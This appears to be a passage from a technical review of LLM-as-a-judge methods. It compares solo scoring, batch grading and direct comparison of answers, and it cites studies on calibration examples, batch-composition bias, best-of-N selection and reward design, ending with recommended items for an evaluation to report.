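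Scored examples have helped only a little so far. Lail and Markham had GPT-5.4 pick the best of four answers by scoring each one separately. The most helpful kind of example they tried, a bad answer with its score, raised the success rate by about two percentage points. An example from a different category of question, such as safety instead of mathematics, worked about as well as a good answer from the same category, so the benefit probably comes from a general sense of the scoring scale.

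Averaging eight scores per answer raised the success rate from 71.7% to 81.5%, mainly by breaking ties, which counted as failures. With averaging, adding a bad example made almost no difference (81.7%). Adding a single sentence about what mattered in each category, such as whether the mathematical reasoning was valid, helped more, raising the rate to 83.6%.

The examples might do more to make scores comparable across questions, but this test can't detect that. Lail and Markham also picked a new example at random for each question, and GPT-5.4 had scored it only once. A few fixed examples, with human-checked scores spread over the whole scale, would be a better reference. A single example with a low score could pull grades down, as earlier scores did in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*.

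### Comparing answers on purpose

Some researchers put answers in the same prompt because they want the judge to compare them. In *BatchEval*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) argued that human graders use both the criteria and the other texts, whereas a judge that sees one text at a time has only the criteria. Their method gives GPT-4 ten texts at a time. The model analyzes all ten and then scores them, with decimals allowed so that it can separate two texts that both deserve about a 2. The method regroups the texts after each round and averages each text's scores over five rounds.

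On a set of chatbot replies, these scores correlated with human ratings at 0.75 on average, compared with 0.68 for the best method that scored each reply alone. Adding scored examples raised that method's correlation to 0.70. Across four kinds of text, Yuan and colleagues report correlations about 10% higher than the best alternatives at 64% of the cost, although the methods that scored texts alone scored each one twenty times.

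The composition of the batches mattered a great deal. The correlation was 0.75 when every batch mixed good and bad texts, 0.73 when batches were random, and 0.67 when each batch contained texts of similar quality. To find out why, they compared the scores $s_i^B$ that texts received in a batch $B$ with the same texts' average scores $\bar{s}_i$ over all rounds:

$$\text{bias}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\,\Big|\sum_{i \in B} (s_i^B - \bar{s}_i)\Big|.$$

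The larger this bias, the lower the correlation with human ratings. Contrast would produce this pattern, because a judge that grades on a curve gives strong texts lower scores when they are batched together than when they are in a mixed batch. However, the formula doesn't measure the direction of the bias, so the evidence doesn't rule out assimilation. Mixing the batches gives all the texts similar peers, so much of the distortion is the same for each text, though the judge is still not separable.

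Correlation measures whether the scores rank texts correctly, not whether they are too high or too low. *BatchEval* therefore provides evidence that comparison helps in ranking texts, but little evidence about absolute grades. The method also depends on the model's ability to handle several texts at once. The much weaker Llama 2 13B gained only from batches of two or three.

The more recent *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) uses joint ranking to reward a model in training. The judge ranks the model's answers to a question in a single prompt, excluding any that failed a correctness check. When the researchers repeated the grading of eight answers to each of 500 questions, the rewards had a variance of 0.016, compared with 0.026 when the judge scored each answer separately. The rewards from joint ranking therefore varied less between calls, but every repetition used the same eight answers, so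 the test didn't measure how much each reward depends on the other answers in the group.

Training on comparisons can also improve a judge that later grades each answer alone. *IRPM* (2026) trains a judge on pairs in which people preferred one answer. The judge scores each answer several times without seeing the other, and training reinforces the scores that put the preferred answer ahead. Frohmann and colleagues found a similar benefit in search, where models that scored one document at a time ranked results better when they had learned from batch scores than from individual scores. The batch scores may contain some contrast, but other documents can no longer influence the model when it grades.

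### Which format for which purpose

To decide whether an answer passes a fixed standard, a judge should grade it alone, with explicit criteria and cached instructions. Averaging the results of a few calls helps with borderline answers. People should set the pass mark using answers they graded themselves. Grading in batches is defensible when the items are clear-cut, as star ratings were, or when the goal is an overall percentage.

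To pick the best of several answers to the same question, a capable judge should usually compare them directly, in both orders. Separate scores can look good overall but fail at this task. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5's separate scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. Most of the variation was between questions, however, and among answers to the same question the correlation was only 0.27. Using these scores to choose one of four answers achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would. On a separate set of pairs, direct comparison raised this figure from 21% to 61%. To rank many models, comparing each with the same mid-ranked model avoids most of the judge calls needed to compare every pair.

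Solo scores are the safer default for training rewards because an answer can't gain by making its rivals look worse. They can also perform well. *CE-RM* (2026) presents a small judge that scores one answer at a time and reports better results than earlier judges, both in choosing among several answers and in training. When solo scores can't distinguish the answers, one compromise, described in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), is to compare every answer in the group with one of them, the pivot. This gives all the other answers the same opponent and reduces the comparisons for a group of eight from 28 to seven. The pivot's quality still affects every reward and, as with any anchor, should be middling. Using a reference answer from outside the group as the pivot avoids giving this role to one of the answers being trained on.

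### What an evaluation should report

Readers can judge the influence of peer answers only if they know what the judge saw. An evaluation that puts several answers in one prompt should therefore report:

- the exact version of the judge, the full prompt, the number of answers in it, and how the evaluators chose, grouped and ordered them
- the share of decisions that change between two random batches, next to the share that change when the same prompt runs twice or has slightly different wording, none of which requires human labels
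- the difference between batch and solo verdicts, including any overall shift in strictness
- the coefficient $\beta$ with its standard error, for each judge separately, since an average over judges that react in opposite directions may be close to zero
- for the selection of a best answer, the share of ties and how often the judge picks the right one

The evaluators should also use answers of known quality to test whether the solo scores are accurate enough to use as the reference. When Guerra and colleagues tested judges without an answer key, the judges rated only 73% of the correct answers 4 or 5 out of 5.
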